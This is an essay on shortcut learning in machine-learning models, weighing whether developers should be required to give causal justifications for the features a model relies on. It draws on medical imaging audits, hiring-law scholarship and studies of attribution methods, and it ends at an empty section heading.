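# Demanding a causal justification for the features a model learns, as a defence against shortcut learning

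## Shortcut learning and why test scores miss it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to predict an answer from something that happens to accompany it in the training data. A classifier that has seen cows mostly on pasture may come to recognize them by the grass, and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. One proposed defence is to require developers to give a *causal justification* for each property of the input that their model relies on. This is a reasoned account, supported by evidence, of the property's causal connection to the outcome. Grass would presumably fail, since it has no part in making an animal a cow. To judge the proposal on harder cases, we need to define some terms and explain why the usual way of testing a model misses shortcuts.

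A *feature* is a property of the input that a model can respond to. In a table of patient records, it may be a named variable such as age. In an image model, it is more often a pattern the model learned during training, such as a texture or a bright mark in one corner, which nobody chose and which may have no name. *Feature reliance* means that changing the feature changes the model's output. A chest X-ray may reveal the patient's sex, and the network may even encode it internally, but the model does not rely on sex if the diagnosis is the same for either sex.

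A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the answer in the training and test data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A new hospital, another brand of scanner or a later year can cause it. After such a shift, models sometimes stay competent but follow the wrong rule or goal, which researchers call *misgeneralization*. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe image networks that label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty. They argue that such a network generalizes remarkably well, but in a direction nobody intended. Many papers call the association behind a shortcut a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it does not reflect the relationship the developers wanted the model to learn, though researchers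 dispute what exactly makes a correlation spurious.

### Why a test set from the same source cannot expose a shortcut

Developers usually split their data at random, train the model on the larger part, and measure its performance on the rest, the test set. This catches a model that has merely memorized its training examples, because memorized answers don't help with new images. It misses shortcuts because a random split leaves the same proportion of grass in both parts, so a rule that uses grass scores about as well on the test set as it did in training.

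Let P be the distribution that the training and test data both come from, and Q the distribution the model will meet in use. The test score of a decision rule f estimates R_P(f), its expected error under P. Suppose two rules f and g give the same answer on every input that P produces. Then R_P(f) = R_P(g), and a larger test set only makes the estimate of this shared error more precise. The errors under Q, R_Q(f) and R_Q(g), may still differ greatly, and a sample from P gives no information about that difference.

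Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location. A person would have gone by shape, as the researchers intended, but nothing in the training data favoured shape over location.

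The survey argues, roughly, that the network learned location instead of shape because networks learn whatever is easiest for them, which depends on their design and training procedure as well as the data. The most common training objective for classifiers does little to make a network learn more once it has found one simple predictor. A convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position in an image. Collecting more data from the same source helps little, because the new photographs of cows will show grass about as often as the old ones. Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, but were found to be using the smell of the paint once the experimenters controlled for it.

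### Three causal patterns behind a correlation

If the data cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended feature, other information is needed, and the obvious candidate is knowledge of what causes what. Epidemiologists record this knowledge in causal diagrams, where each variable is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Three patterns in these diagrams are enough for most of what follows.

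- Feature → outcome. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, so smoking is a *causal feature* for a model that predicts lung cancer.
- Outcome → feature. Pneumonia clouds the lungs on an X-ray, so the cloudiness is an *anticausal feature* for a model that predicts pneumonia.
- Feature ← third variable → outcome. Smoking stains the fingers and also causes cancer. Stained fingers predict cancer without either one influencing the other, which makes them a *proxy*, a feature that predicts the outcome only by standing in for another variable.

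All three produce a correlation, and in a table of data the three correlations can look exactly alike.

*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) defines shortcuts using diagrams of this kind. Its example is a model that learns to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays supplied by four hospitals and is then used in a fifth. One arrow in the diagram runs from the disease to lung opacity, the cloudiness that a radiologist looks for. Another runs from the disease to a watermark printed in the corner of the image, because infection influences which hospital admits the patient, and the hospital determines the watermark.

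Lung opacity and the watermark are both effects of the disease, so the direction of the arrows does not tell them apart. Bellamy and colleagues distinguish them by whether the connection to the disease holds where the model is used. COVID-19 affects the lungs in any hospital, but the link through the watermark depends on where one health system happened to send its patients and on what that hospital printed. They define a feature as a shortcut if at least one of the paths that tie it to the outcome in the training setting is missing or different in the setting of use. They give examples of all three patterns, including a feature that influences the outcome where the model was trained but not where it is used. If the first hospital's district had more infection to begin with, geography would instead be the third variable behind both the disease and the watermark, and the model would fail at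 the fifth hospital in the same way.

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on where the model is used. The watermark remains informative inside the original four hospitals, so a justification has to name the settings it covers. Bellamy and colleagues hold that only causal knowledge can distinguish shortcuts from other predictive features. That seems slightly too strong, since images from a fifth hospital would expose the watermark as a shortcut without a causal diagram. But developers seldom have data from every place where a model will be used, and they have to rely on causal reasoning for the rest. Bellamy and colleagues also concede that their definition lacks a quantitative measure of when a path counts as conserved.

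### The watermark in numbers

Geirhos and colleagues describe a real case much like the watermark, in which a pneumonia classifier performed surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that staff place on the scan, and it combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital to make its predictions.

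Two hospitals supply 1,000 images each. The disease affects 40% of patients at the first hospital and 5% at the second. Only the first hospital prints a watermark on its images.

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital (watermark) | 400 | 600 |
| Second hospital (no watermark) | 50 | 950 |
| Total | 450 | 1,550 |

A model that used only the watermark and gave every marked image a high score would correctly flag 400 of the 450 diseased patients and wrongly flag 600 of the 1,550 healthy ones.

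The usual summary of such performance is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Here, the probability that the diseased patient has the watermark and the healthy one lacks it is 400/450 × 950/1,550, or about 0.545. The probability that they tie, because both have the mark or neither does, is 0.412, half of which is 0.206. A model that has learned nothing about lungs therefore gets an AUC of about 0.75.

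If the developers hold back a random fifth of the images for testing, they can expect some 90 diseased patients, 80 of them with the watermark, and 310 healthy ones, 120 of them with it. These proportions are the same as in the full dataset, so the AUC is the same too. At a third hospital that prints no watermark, every patient gets the same score, so every pair of diseased and healthy patients ties and the AUC is 0.5.

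The AUC was already 0.5 within each of the original hospitals, because every patient at the first has the mark and no patient at the second does. It reached 0.75 overall only because it also includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. A developer could see this by computing the AUC separately for each hospital, but would only think to do so if they already suspected that the hospital mattered.

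*Transfer learning for T-cell response prediction* did make such a correction, on a model that predicts whether a protein fragment will provoke an immune response. The virus or organism that a fragment came from corresponds to the hospital. Fragments from one human herpesvirus were mostly positive and those from vaccinia virus mostly negative, and the model's scores leaned towards the majority answer for each source. Correcting for either the source or the type of molecule that displays the fragment to immune cells lowered the AUC by 0.06, and correcting for both lowered it by another 0.07.

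Trained networks rarely rely on a shortcut alone, and a mixture of shortcut and genuine features can be harder to notice. Suppose that lung opacity is six times as common among diseased patients as among healthy ones at every hospital. A patient with opacity then has an 80% chance of disease at the first hospital and a 24% chance at the second, and a model that uses both opacity and the watermark will learn to assign these risks. If the model is then used at a third hospital, where 40% of patients are ill and no image has a watermark, it will give a risk of 24% to patients with opacity, whose true risk is 80%. Even the AUC at the new hospital would not reveal the error, because the scores all drop together and the ranking of patients does not change.

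### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built many models that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays with great accuracy. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington doubted these results and published an audit in 2021. Most of the original papers described how to build a model but didn't provide the trained model. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* recounts that the team therefore designed a network representative of those in dozens of studies, varied it slightly, and audited hundreds of versions.

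Their suspicion came from how the training data was assembled. Because the disease was new, there were few images, and in the extreme case all the positive ones came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. A network can then reach a near-perfect score by recognizing which collection an image came from. Janizek called this worst-case confounding, and pointed out that the statistical corrections for milder cases do not work when the collection and the diagnosis are perfectly associated.

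The audit's models kept their high performance on images held back from the original dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on images from a second dataset, which stood in for new hospitals, according to the university's Allen School of computer science (2021). The team also trained models on the second dataset, which seemed safer because its images came from a single region. Those models showed a corresponding drop on outside data.

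A fall in accuracy shows that something is wrong but not what, so the researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the corners of the image, the patient's diaphragm, or the small letters that mark left and right. When the researchers swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, they found that the models' performance depended on them, which is direct evidence of reliance in the sense defined above. Janizek told Physics World that the choice of network architecture made little difference, while better data made a large one. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later reported a compatible result. Image sharpness and contrast were enough to separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a popular open collection that computer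 scientists had assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

DeGrave thought it unlikely that doctors had relied much on these models, since they had a laboratory test for the disease. He also gave an example of a shortcut that is harder to rule out by asking for a causal justification than a stray letter in the corner of the image. A model might judge from the image that a patient is elderly and raise the probability of COVID-19 accordingly. Age is legitimately connected to the disease, but a physician who reads the output as a finding about the lungs would still be misled.

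### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), a Dartmouth team, reversed the experiment by picking outcomes that no X-ray could plausibly show. They trained ResNet18, a small, standard image network, to predict from knee X-rays alone which patients avoid refried beans and which avoid beer. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection, and numbered over 25,000 according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The models reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, the latter close to what the watermark produced in the example above. If the outcome had been something a knee might conceivably reveal, such as a future need for surgery, 0.73 could have passed for a modest discovery.

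The third causal pattern is a likely explanation. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), a related study of the same collection, showed that a network could tell with over 95% accuracy which clinical centre had taken an X-ray, and that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between centres. Where people live has some influence on what they eat and drink, and it also determines which machine takes their X-ray.

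When the team tried to remove the shortcuts by taking out variables such as the machine's manufacturer and the site, the models picked up other subtle patterns, as Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* describes. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls the attempts only marginally successful. Hill explains there that a network blocked from learning one such element will learn another that it had previously ignored. The network could even learn to predict the year in which an X-ray was taken. If a rule requires developers to justify their features one by one, a developer who removes an unjustified feature and retrains has a new model, and the justifications written for the old one may no longer describe it.

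According to the paper, a network's ability to learn to recognize the year or the site does not prove that it uses them when it predicts something else. That ability "merely establishes potential", in the words that Health Imaging quotes. The 95% accuracy for clinical centres therefore shows that information about the site is available to exploit, but not how much of the 0.73 depends on it.

### Newer models

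Both studies used convolutional networks trained for a single task. Many newer systems are instead adapted from a foundation model, a large model pre-trained on broad data. Pre-training has not removed shortcut learning. *RoentMod* tested existing chest X-ray models, including foundation models, by inserting a synthetic sign of one disease into an image, and found that the models' predictions of other diseases also rose. *SHORTKIT-ML*, from 2026, warns that a shortcut in a shared pre-trained model can spread to every task built on it. It lists a documented anticausal case in which models recognized a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A model that depends on the drain works best on patients who no longer need a diagnosis.

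Outside medicine, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, studied models that guess which application produced a stream of encrypted network traffic. Pre-trained models score best on this task, but earlier work found that some of them rely on a timestamp field in the packet headers. This field can identify an application within one dataset but is useless once a device randomizes it or switches it off. Wang and colleagues look for such fields before training. They treat a field as a potential shortcut if it correlates strongly with the answer, behaves unstably from one dataset to another, and has a meaning that suggests "no causal or protocol-level connection" to the class. Engineers can apply that last test because they can look up each field's purpose in the protocol's specification, but no such specification exists for the patterns in a knee X-ray.

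## The argument for demanding a causal reason

A rule requiring causal justifications would make developers write a specification for the features a model has learned, like those engineers already have for a protocol's fields. Before a model goes into use, its developer or the organization deploying it lists the features the model relies on. For each feature, the developer explains the causal path from it to the outcome in the settings where people will use the model. A reviewer with the power to refuse, such as a regulator, a court or a hospital's safety board, decides whether the explanation is sound. If it isn't, the developer must remove the feature and retrain the model, restrict the model to settings where the causal link holds, or abandon that use.

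The causal path may run in any direction, so lung opacity would pass even though it is an effect of the disease. The watermark would fail for any use outside the original hospitals.

The difficulty of the task depends partly on the audience. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) want companies to tell people what change in their data would have altered an automated decision about them, but decline to require a causal model for this. They consider it "extremely challenging" to work out how, say, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies depend on one another and to explain the result to a lay audience. They also suspect that doing so may be irrelevant, though they allow that causal models could help experts. A specialist reviewer is easier to explain causes to, and needs a causal path for each feature rather than a full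 causal model. This is still a lot of work if a model relies on hundreds of features.

### Three strengths of demand

Reviewers could demand a stronger or weaker justification for the features a model learns. *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (Kim, 2017) cites a study in which employees who had installed a new web browser stayed longer in their jobs than those who used the one already on the computer. A hiring model might rely on browser choice.

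- *Any intelligible reason.* The employer says that choosing a browser shows initiative. This makes the correlation seem less odd but commits the employer to no particular causal path. An executive at the company involved gave a reason of this kind, which Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, quote: installing Firefox shows that someone is an informed consumer.
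- *A plausible causal story.* The employer names a path. Conscientious people both change default settings and stay in their jobs. The story fits what psychologists know, but nobody has tested it.
- *A causal account backed by evidence.* The employer measures conscientiousness, finds that browser choice predicts little among equally conscientious people, and finds the same at other companies.

A developer can come up with an intelligible reason for a feature in an afternoon, and requiring one excludes almost no features. Requiring evidence for that reason may mean a separate study for each feature, though the evidence can also show the developer what to measure instead. In this example, the browser is a proxy for conscientiousness, and an employer who can measure conscientiousness directly no longer needs to know the browser.

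### The police department that hired carnivores

*Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2016), by the law professor James Grimmelmann and the epidemiologist Daniel Westreich, is a mock court opinion that argues for demanding a causal justification. The court is in Zootopia, a state of talking animals borrowed from the Disney film, where American employment law applies.

Zootopia's police department has trained a model on thousands of facts about its past and present employees, including their times in the 100-metre dash, their snack preferences and their favourite pop songs. An officer deleted species from the files before training. The model predicts an applicant's job-performance score after five years. The department used to hire herbivores roughly in proportion to their share of applicants, but since it adopted the model it has hired almost only carnivores.

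In a fictional case, an association of ruminants sues under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and four officers represent the training data. When a hiring practice disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally, the employer must show that the practice is a business necessity. The lower courts accept the correlation between the model's scores and job performance as sufficient, and leave the plaintiffs to find an equally accurate model that discriminates less.

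| Officer | Diet | Job score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The model is right on average. The two officers with a model score of 100 have a mean job score of 100, and the two with 150 have a mean of 150. Across all four, the correlation between the model's score and the job score is about 0.45. But anyone who knew only the officers' diets could have made the same predictions, and so could a model that used only home addresses, since polar bears and dingoes live in separate districts. If these four were applicants, the department, with its threshold of 120, would admit Bert and Denise and exclude Charles, whose job score is 50 points higher than Bert's.

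Two explanations fit the correlation. The model may have found qualities that police work requires and that are more common among carnivores. Or it may have reconstructed the missing species column, in which case it predicts performance only because carnivores score higher on performance for other reasons, such as past discrimination within the force. The mock court holds that the department must show that its scores explain performance, and sends the case back to give the department a chance to do so.

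For this table, it would be enough to run a simpler test of whether the model can distinguish between members of the same group. It cannot distinguish Amy from Charles among the herbivores or Bert from Denise among the carnivores, just as the watermark could not be used to rank patients within one hospital. The test requires the species column, which the department deleted. Kim argues that employers should keep data on race and sex because such tests require them. Discrimination law also identifies which variables to suspect. Developers looking for shortcuts have no such list, since any token or font might be one, so the case for asking about causes is stronger for them than it is in Zootopia.

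Grimmelmann and Westreich think a good explanation identifies the hidden variables that link a feature to the outcome and shows that none of them is a protected characteristic. Running speed is easy to explain, because fast officers catch more suspects. The model also gives 1.8 extra points to officers like the one who built it if their favourite song is "Try Everything". The department could defend this with evidence that up-tempo music motivates officers to exercise and that exercise helps them in pursuits. If motivated officers already prefer such music, the song doesn't improve their performance, but the department has learned that it should measure motivation directly.

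It is harder to say which of the three strengths the court adopts. It endorses a 1997 guideline in which an American bank regulator asked only for an "understandable relationship" between a variable and creditworthiness. It accepts two established methods of validating employment tests because each supplies "a plausible causal story with a reasonable evidentiary foundation". For the song, it wants empirical evidence. It then adds that a causal showing is not "absolutely required", though there are good policy reasons to prefer one. Grimmelmann and Westreich don't spell out what else would satisfy the court. Proof that the scores separate strong officers from weak ones within each species would presumably help. But the court also rejects purely statistical validation, so its position is not entirely consistent.

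They are clearer about why the burden belongs with the model's owner. The department has the training data, the algorithm and the record of decisions, while rejected applicants have none of these. If the department had to bear the consequences of the model's obscurity, it would have a reason to reduce it, "either by mining less or by explaining more". The court would not force the department to publish its model, but a department that kept the model secret could not cite its accuracy as a defence. The department also could not gain by avoiding the question of how the model works, because the test does not depend on what the employer knew about this.

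The burden arises only when an employer has delegated selection to an algorithmically derived model and the results disadvantage a protected group. The COVID-19 classifiers would not have triggered it, since their errors had no known connection to race or sex. A general defence against shortcuts needs a wider trigger, and its drawbacks would affect many more models. Even the narrow version is a proposal, not law. In a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, the reviewer praises the argument but notes that the lack of an explanation currently plays no role in discrimination doctrine.

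### Kim's rule for hiring algorithms

Kim, also a law professor, proposes a similar rule to fix a defect in the existing defence. An employer may justify a test with unequal effects by showing that it is job related. A data-mined model is job related almost by definition, because the software picked the variables for their correlation with the job outcome. Kim would require the employer to prove that the model is "statistically valid and substantively meaningful".

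Statistical validity requires that the data be accurate and representative, and that the model's developers have not omitted a variable that would change the result. In Kim's example, former soldiers may look like worse managers only because recruits have less education on average, and may look like better ones once the model includes education.

The other half of the test concerns what the variables measure. Kim cites a finding that people who "like" curly fries on Facebook tend to be more intelligent. If nothing causal connects the two, the correlation may disappear, and an employer who relies on it will keep rejecting people for a reason that no longer predicts intelligence. The employer may not find out, because it never sees the work of the applicants it rejected, whereas a bank hears from customers when its software wrongly blocks a purchase. Demanding a causal reason therefore has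 a purpose beyond fairness, since the usual assumption that developers will find and correct errors fails in the settings where a shortcut does most harm.

Selbst and Barocas read Kim as limiting models to features with an intuitive link to the outcome, but her own wording seems looser. She writes that an interpretable model at least lets people debate whether a feature is acceptable, and that an employer should not be able to defend a model nobody can interpret by citing correlation. She also worries that strict liability would discourage employers from examining their models, or from using algorithms at all.

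### The four premises

Extended from hiring to machine learning in general, the argument has four premises:

1. *Reliance can be recovered.* Developers can find the features a model relies on and describe them in terms that a reviewer understands.
2. *Reviewers can judge the causal link.* They can tell a sound account of the connection from one that merely sounds right.
3. *Causal features generalize and others fail.* A feature with a sound causal justification keeps predicting after a distribution shift, and a feature without one tends not to.
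4. *Developers answer truthfully.* They report the features they found, and the reasons they actually have.

If all four are true, models that pass review will rely on fewer shortcuts than models that have only passed a test.

If developers cannot recover which features a model relies on, they will justify the wrong list. The team behind the pneumonia classifier could have written an excellent justification for using lung opacity while the model relied on a metal token. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are too complex and interdependent for anyone to follow, and nonintuitive when people can see the rules but cannot say why they should hold. Removing inscrutability would establish the first premise, that reliance can be recovered, but not the second. *FADO* (2026) illustrates this gap with small simulated datasets and SHAP, a popular attribution method that scores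 how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Some features with high scores were effects of the outcome, so changing them would not have changed the outcome.

If reviewers judge causal links badly, they will approve shortcuts that come with a good story and reject sound features that don't. Researchers had found that a network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. While writing about this, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal was the one in the snow, and concluded that the story would have convinced them equally well the other way round. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a similar temptation in hospitals. A clinician who learns that low blood pressure contributed to a sepsis alert may conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure. This is medically plausible, but the explanation shows only that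 the model used low blood pressure as a feature.

Stating the causal question may help reviewers even when they cannot settle it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites work on policymakers who disagreed about whether insurers could fairly use credit-based scores. Their moral disagreement matched a disagreement about which unobserved causes produced the correlations, and a causal diagram would have shown them where they differed.

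The third premise, that causal features generalize better than others, matters more for shortcuts than for discrimination. The mock court objects to using species to predict police performance in Zootopia, even though species will remain predictive for as long as the effects of past discrimination last. A developer who only wants reliable predictions has no separate reason to reject a predictive feature. If causal features did not generalize better, the review would reduce accuracy without improving reliability. A feature may also influence the outcome in one setting but not in another, so the premise holds only if the justification covers the setting where the model is used.

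If developers answered untruthfully, the review would only test how well they could write a justification. Selbst and Barocas imagine an engineer who must defend the use of social media data in a credit model. She could say that people befriend others like themselves, so friends' low credit scores are informative. A reviewer might accept this explanation, even though she would know that she had thought of it afterwards and that it might have little to do with why the data predict default. Developers can also leave a feature off the list or avoid looking for it.

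The review stops a shortcut only if the developer finds it and reports it, and the reviewer rejects the causal justification given for it. If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, about half of all shortcuts would still get through. Stopping the other half might well be worthwhile, depending on how many useful features reviewers also reject.

### Accuracy without explanation

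The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge a model by its verified accuracy on a specified task and should not make explanation a general condition for using it. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) calls this position reliabilism and describes its rationale as a consistency argument, according to which models should meet the same evidential standards as other medical interventions.

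By those standards, not knowing the mechanism is normal. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors badly, which is a reason for reviewers not to accept a plausible story alone. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although each presumably had a causal story good enough to attract investment.

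London thinks it reasonable to expect explanations from structural engineers, whose causal knowledge is nearly complete. For medicine, he proposes restricting each system to the tasks for which it has proved accurate. Developers would test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real settings, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it afterwards. These checks are much more demanding than a test on a random split, and a classifier that relied on a watermark would probably fail them.

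The comparison with aspirin supports London's argument less than it seems to. A randomized trial can show that taking aspirin causes pain relief, even when the mechanism is unknown. A model's accuracy on stored images is only an association. The equivalent of the aspirin trial is a trial of the model in use, which London does ask for, and it could show that the model helped patients at the participating hospitals. But aspirin acts on body chemistry that varies little between hospitals, while a shortcut may depend on a scanner or an admission policy that can change within a week. Extending the result to another hospital therefore requires a causal argument about the model's features, namely that whatever the model relies on is still in place there.

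In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since developers can validate every model thoroughly and still explain those whose reasons matter to their users. They also dispute the analogy between predictive models and drugs. A model may be more like a radiography machine, which only specialists are allowed to operate because it can fail in ways the operator has to understand. They add that trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients, and go out of date. Explanations could help developers discard clinically implausible models before anyone pays for a trial.

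This last suggestion seems weaker than the others. Cinà and colleagues cite the low success rate of drug trials in support, but the drugs that failed had already been screened for plausibility. Cinà and colleagues also concede that explanation techniques generally show how a model behaves and provide no evidence about causal effects in the world, so a developer would have to find causal evidence elsewhere.

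London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate diagnoses lead to deaths. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply that preferring more accurate models over more understandable ones may be a lethal prejudice too. Patients benefit from a diagnosis only if physicians interpret it well and patients respond to it, so a less accurate system that people understand may lead to better health than a more accurate one that they don't. Trials could settle this for any given pair of systems, and London would accept that method. The argument supports making models understandable, but it leaves open whether each feature also needs a causal defence.

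### A record of how the model was built

Selbst and Barocas also want to hold developers to account but doubt that people can do so by judging features. Intuition works in obvious cases, such as recognising that snow is not part of a wolf. But if a pneumonia model relied on a history of skin cancer, even a specialist might not know whether this was an artefact or a discovery. Much of the value of machine learning lies in finding relationships that nobody would have guessed, and intuition cannot assess these.

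Critics of strange features must therefore rely on a default assumption. Computer scientists who inspect models tend to keep a feature unless it is obviously wrong, whereas Grimmelmann and Westreich discard it unless somebody can show that it is right. Until then, they presume that the model has learned a protected characteristic. Selbst and Barocas object that the model may have learned a legitimate variable that nobody has thought of. Requiring a causal reason would not make models intuitive either, because careful experiments also find causal relationships that nobody expected.

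They would rather have developers document what the model was meant to predict and why, which data and features they considered, which alternatives they rejected, and how people use the output. The record could be public, like an environmental impact statement, or stay private until it is needed in a lawsuit or requested by a regulator. In their example, a lender's model uses social media data and disadvantages Black applicants. When asked why the data should bear on creditworthiness, the lead engineer can only answer that "the data says so", and under Grimmelmann and Westreich's rule the lender loses. But the record might show that the team had tested the model with and without these data and found that including them reduced the racial disparity. In that case, forbidding the data would have hurt the people the rule was meant to protect.

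This criticism is hard to answer if the demand is for intelligible reasons and plausible stories. It has less force against a demand for evidence, since a surprising feature can be accepted if a study supports it, as the favourite song could in Zootopia. Selbst and Barocas grant that models built on causal mechanisms would predict more reliably. They set this advantage aside because the critics they address want to know whether a decision is justified, which accuracy alone can't show them. But people worried about shortcuts care most about whether a model stays reliable in new conditions.

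Documentation can still expose some shortcuts with less work than a review of features. If a single line had recorded where the positive and negative COVID-19 images came from, a reader would have seen the risk before anyone trained a network. That line would not have revealed that the network used the letters marking left and right, or whether a model trained on better data still did. Similarly, the lender's record gives a good reason for including social media data, but no reason to expect that the data will still predict default when people change how they use social media. Selbst and Barocas acknowledge that intuition and documentation will both fail to explain some models, and they expect documentation to reduce the number of such cases without eliminating them.

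## Finding the features a model relies on

The argument's first premise is that developers can recover the features a model relies on. Most tools for inspecting a trained model observe what is there, such as the information a network contains or the pixels its output is sensitive to. Fewer carry out an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing one feature, in the input or inside the model, to see what else changes. Whether a model relies on a feature depends on what happens when that feature changes, so developers need an intervention to establish the reliance that observation can only suggest.

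### Encoded but not used

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect conditions such as pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. They then froze each network's inner layers and trained a *probe*, a small model that estimates a property from a network's internal activity, to predict the patient's age. For the effusion network, the probe was wrong by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age from the start. The effusion network had therefore encoded some information about age without being trained to, but this result does not show whether it used that information in its diagnosis.

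A unit can correlate with a network's output without affecting it. Suppose that two units in a toy network have the same value for every real image, 1 if the patient is over sixty and 0 if younger, and that the output depends only on the second unit. The first unit then correlates perfectly with the output, but setting it to 0 does not change the output.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example of this form and prove a more general result in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Observations show how the output varies over the internal states that real inputs produce. An intervention may push the network in a direction in which those states never vary. Two networks that agree on every real input can then respond in opposite ways, so no correlation or probe can tell a researcher the size of the effect, or even its sign. Test sets have a similar weakness, but here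 the researcher has the network and can run the intervention.

### Attribution maps

For an image, the scores from an attribution method form a map, like the saliency maps in the COVID-19 audit. The simplest method computes a gradient for each pixel, which is how fast the output changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter. *Integrated gradients* starts from a blank image, fades in the real one step by step, averages each pixel's gradients along the way, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts from the output and distributes its score backwards, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it.

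These calculations all concern single pixels. A shortcut is usually a pattern spread over many pixels, and brightening one pixel slightly is not the same as removing a hospital's tag from the image. The developer still has to look at the map, recognize the tag and conclude that the model relies on it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether post hoc explanations can reveal a shortcut when nobody knows what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, after adding an artefact (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To check whether a network had learned the artefact, they added it to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They classed a network as reliant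 if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10%. Because this check is an intervention, they knew which networks had a shortcut before they tested any explanation.

Attribution maps and a method that measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user names both detected the artefact when it was plainly visible and the researchers knew about it. Both did worse on the blur. The maps also tended to indicate reliance in networks that had none. On images without the artefact, no method reliably separated reliant networks from normal ones. That is a severe test, since a developer's own images would usually include some with the tag.

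The team also ran a blinded study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, using one of three kinds of explanation or none. The researchers warned only one of two groups that there might be artefacts. No kind of explanation helped the unwarned group detect the shortcut, while only the concept method helped the warned group, and only for visible artefacts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure that can compare explanations of any type, and takes a more hopeful view of whether some of them can reveal unsuspected shortcuts.

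A newer experiment gives a reason to doubt attribution maps even when they highlight the right spot. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. One version of the data had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and a third had no watermark. Only the lopsided version produced a shortcut. The network trained on it reached an AUC of 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common among cats and dogs, while the network trained on the balanced version stayed at about 0.89 on both.

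The researchers then applied five popular attribution methods. When an image had a watermark, the pixels under it received about twice the average importance, whichever data the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while the choice of lopsided or balanced training data explained 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps. When the team reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels rather than bright ones had high numbers, two of the methods gave the area less importance with a watermark than without. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly follow how salient something is in the image.

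The maps were partly right about reliance. The network trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half of them had a watermark, so an unfamiliar watermark did affect it and deserved some importance. But the maps gave almost no help in distinguishing the network trained on lopsided data, where a highlighted watermark did indicate a shortcut, from the one trained on balanced data, where it did not.

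### Editing the input

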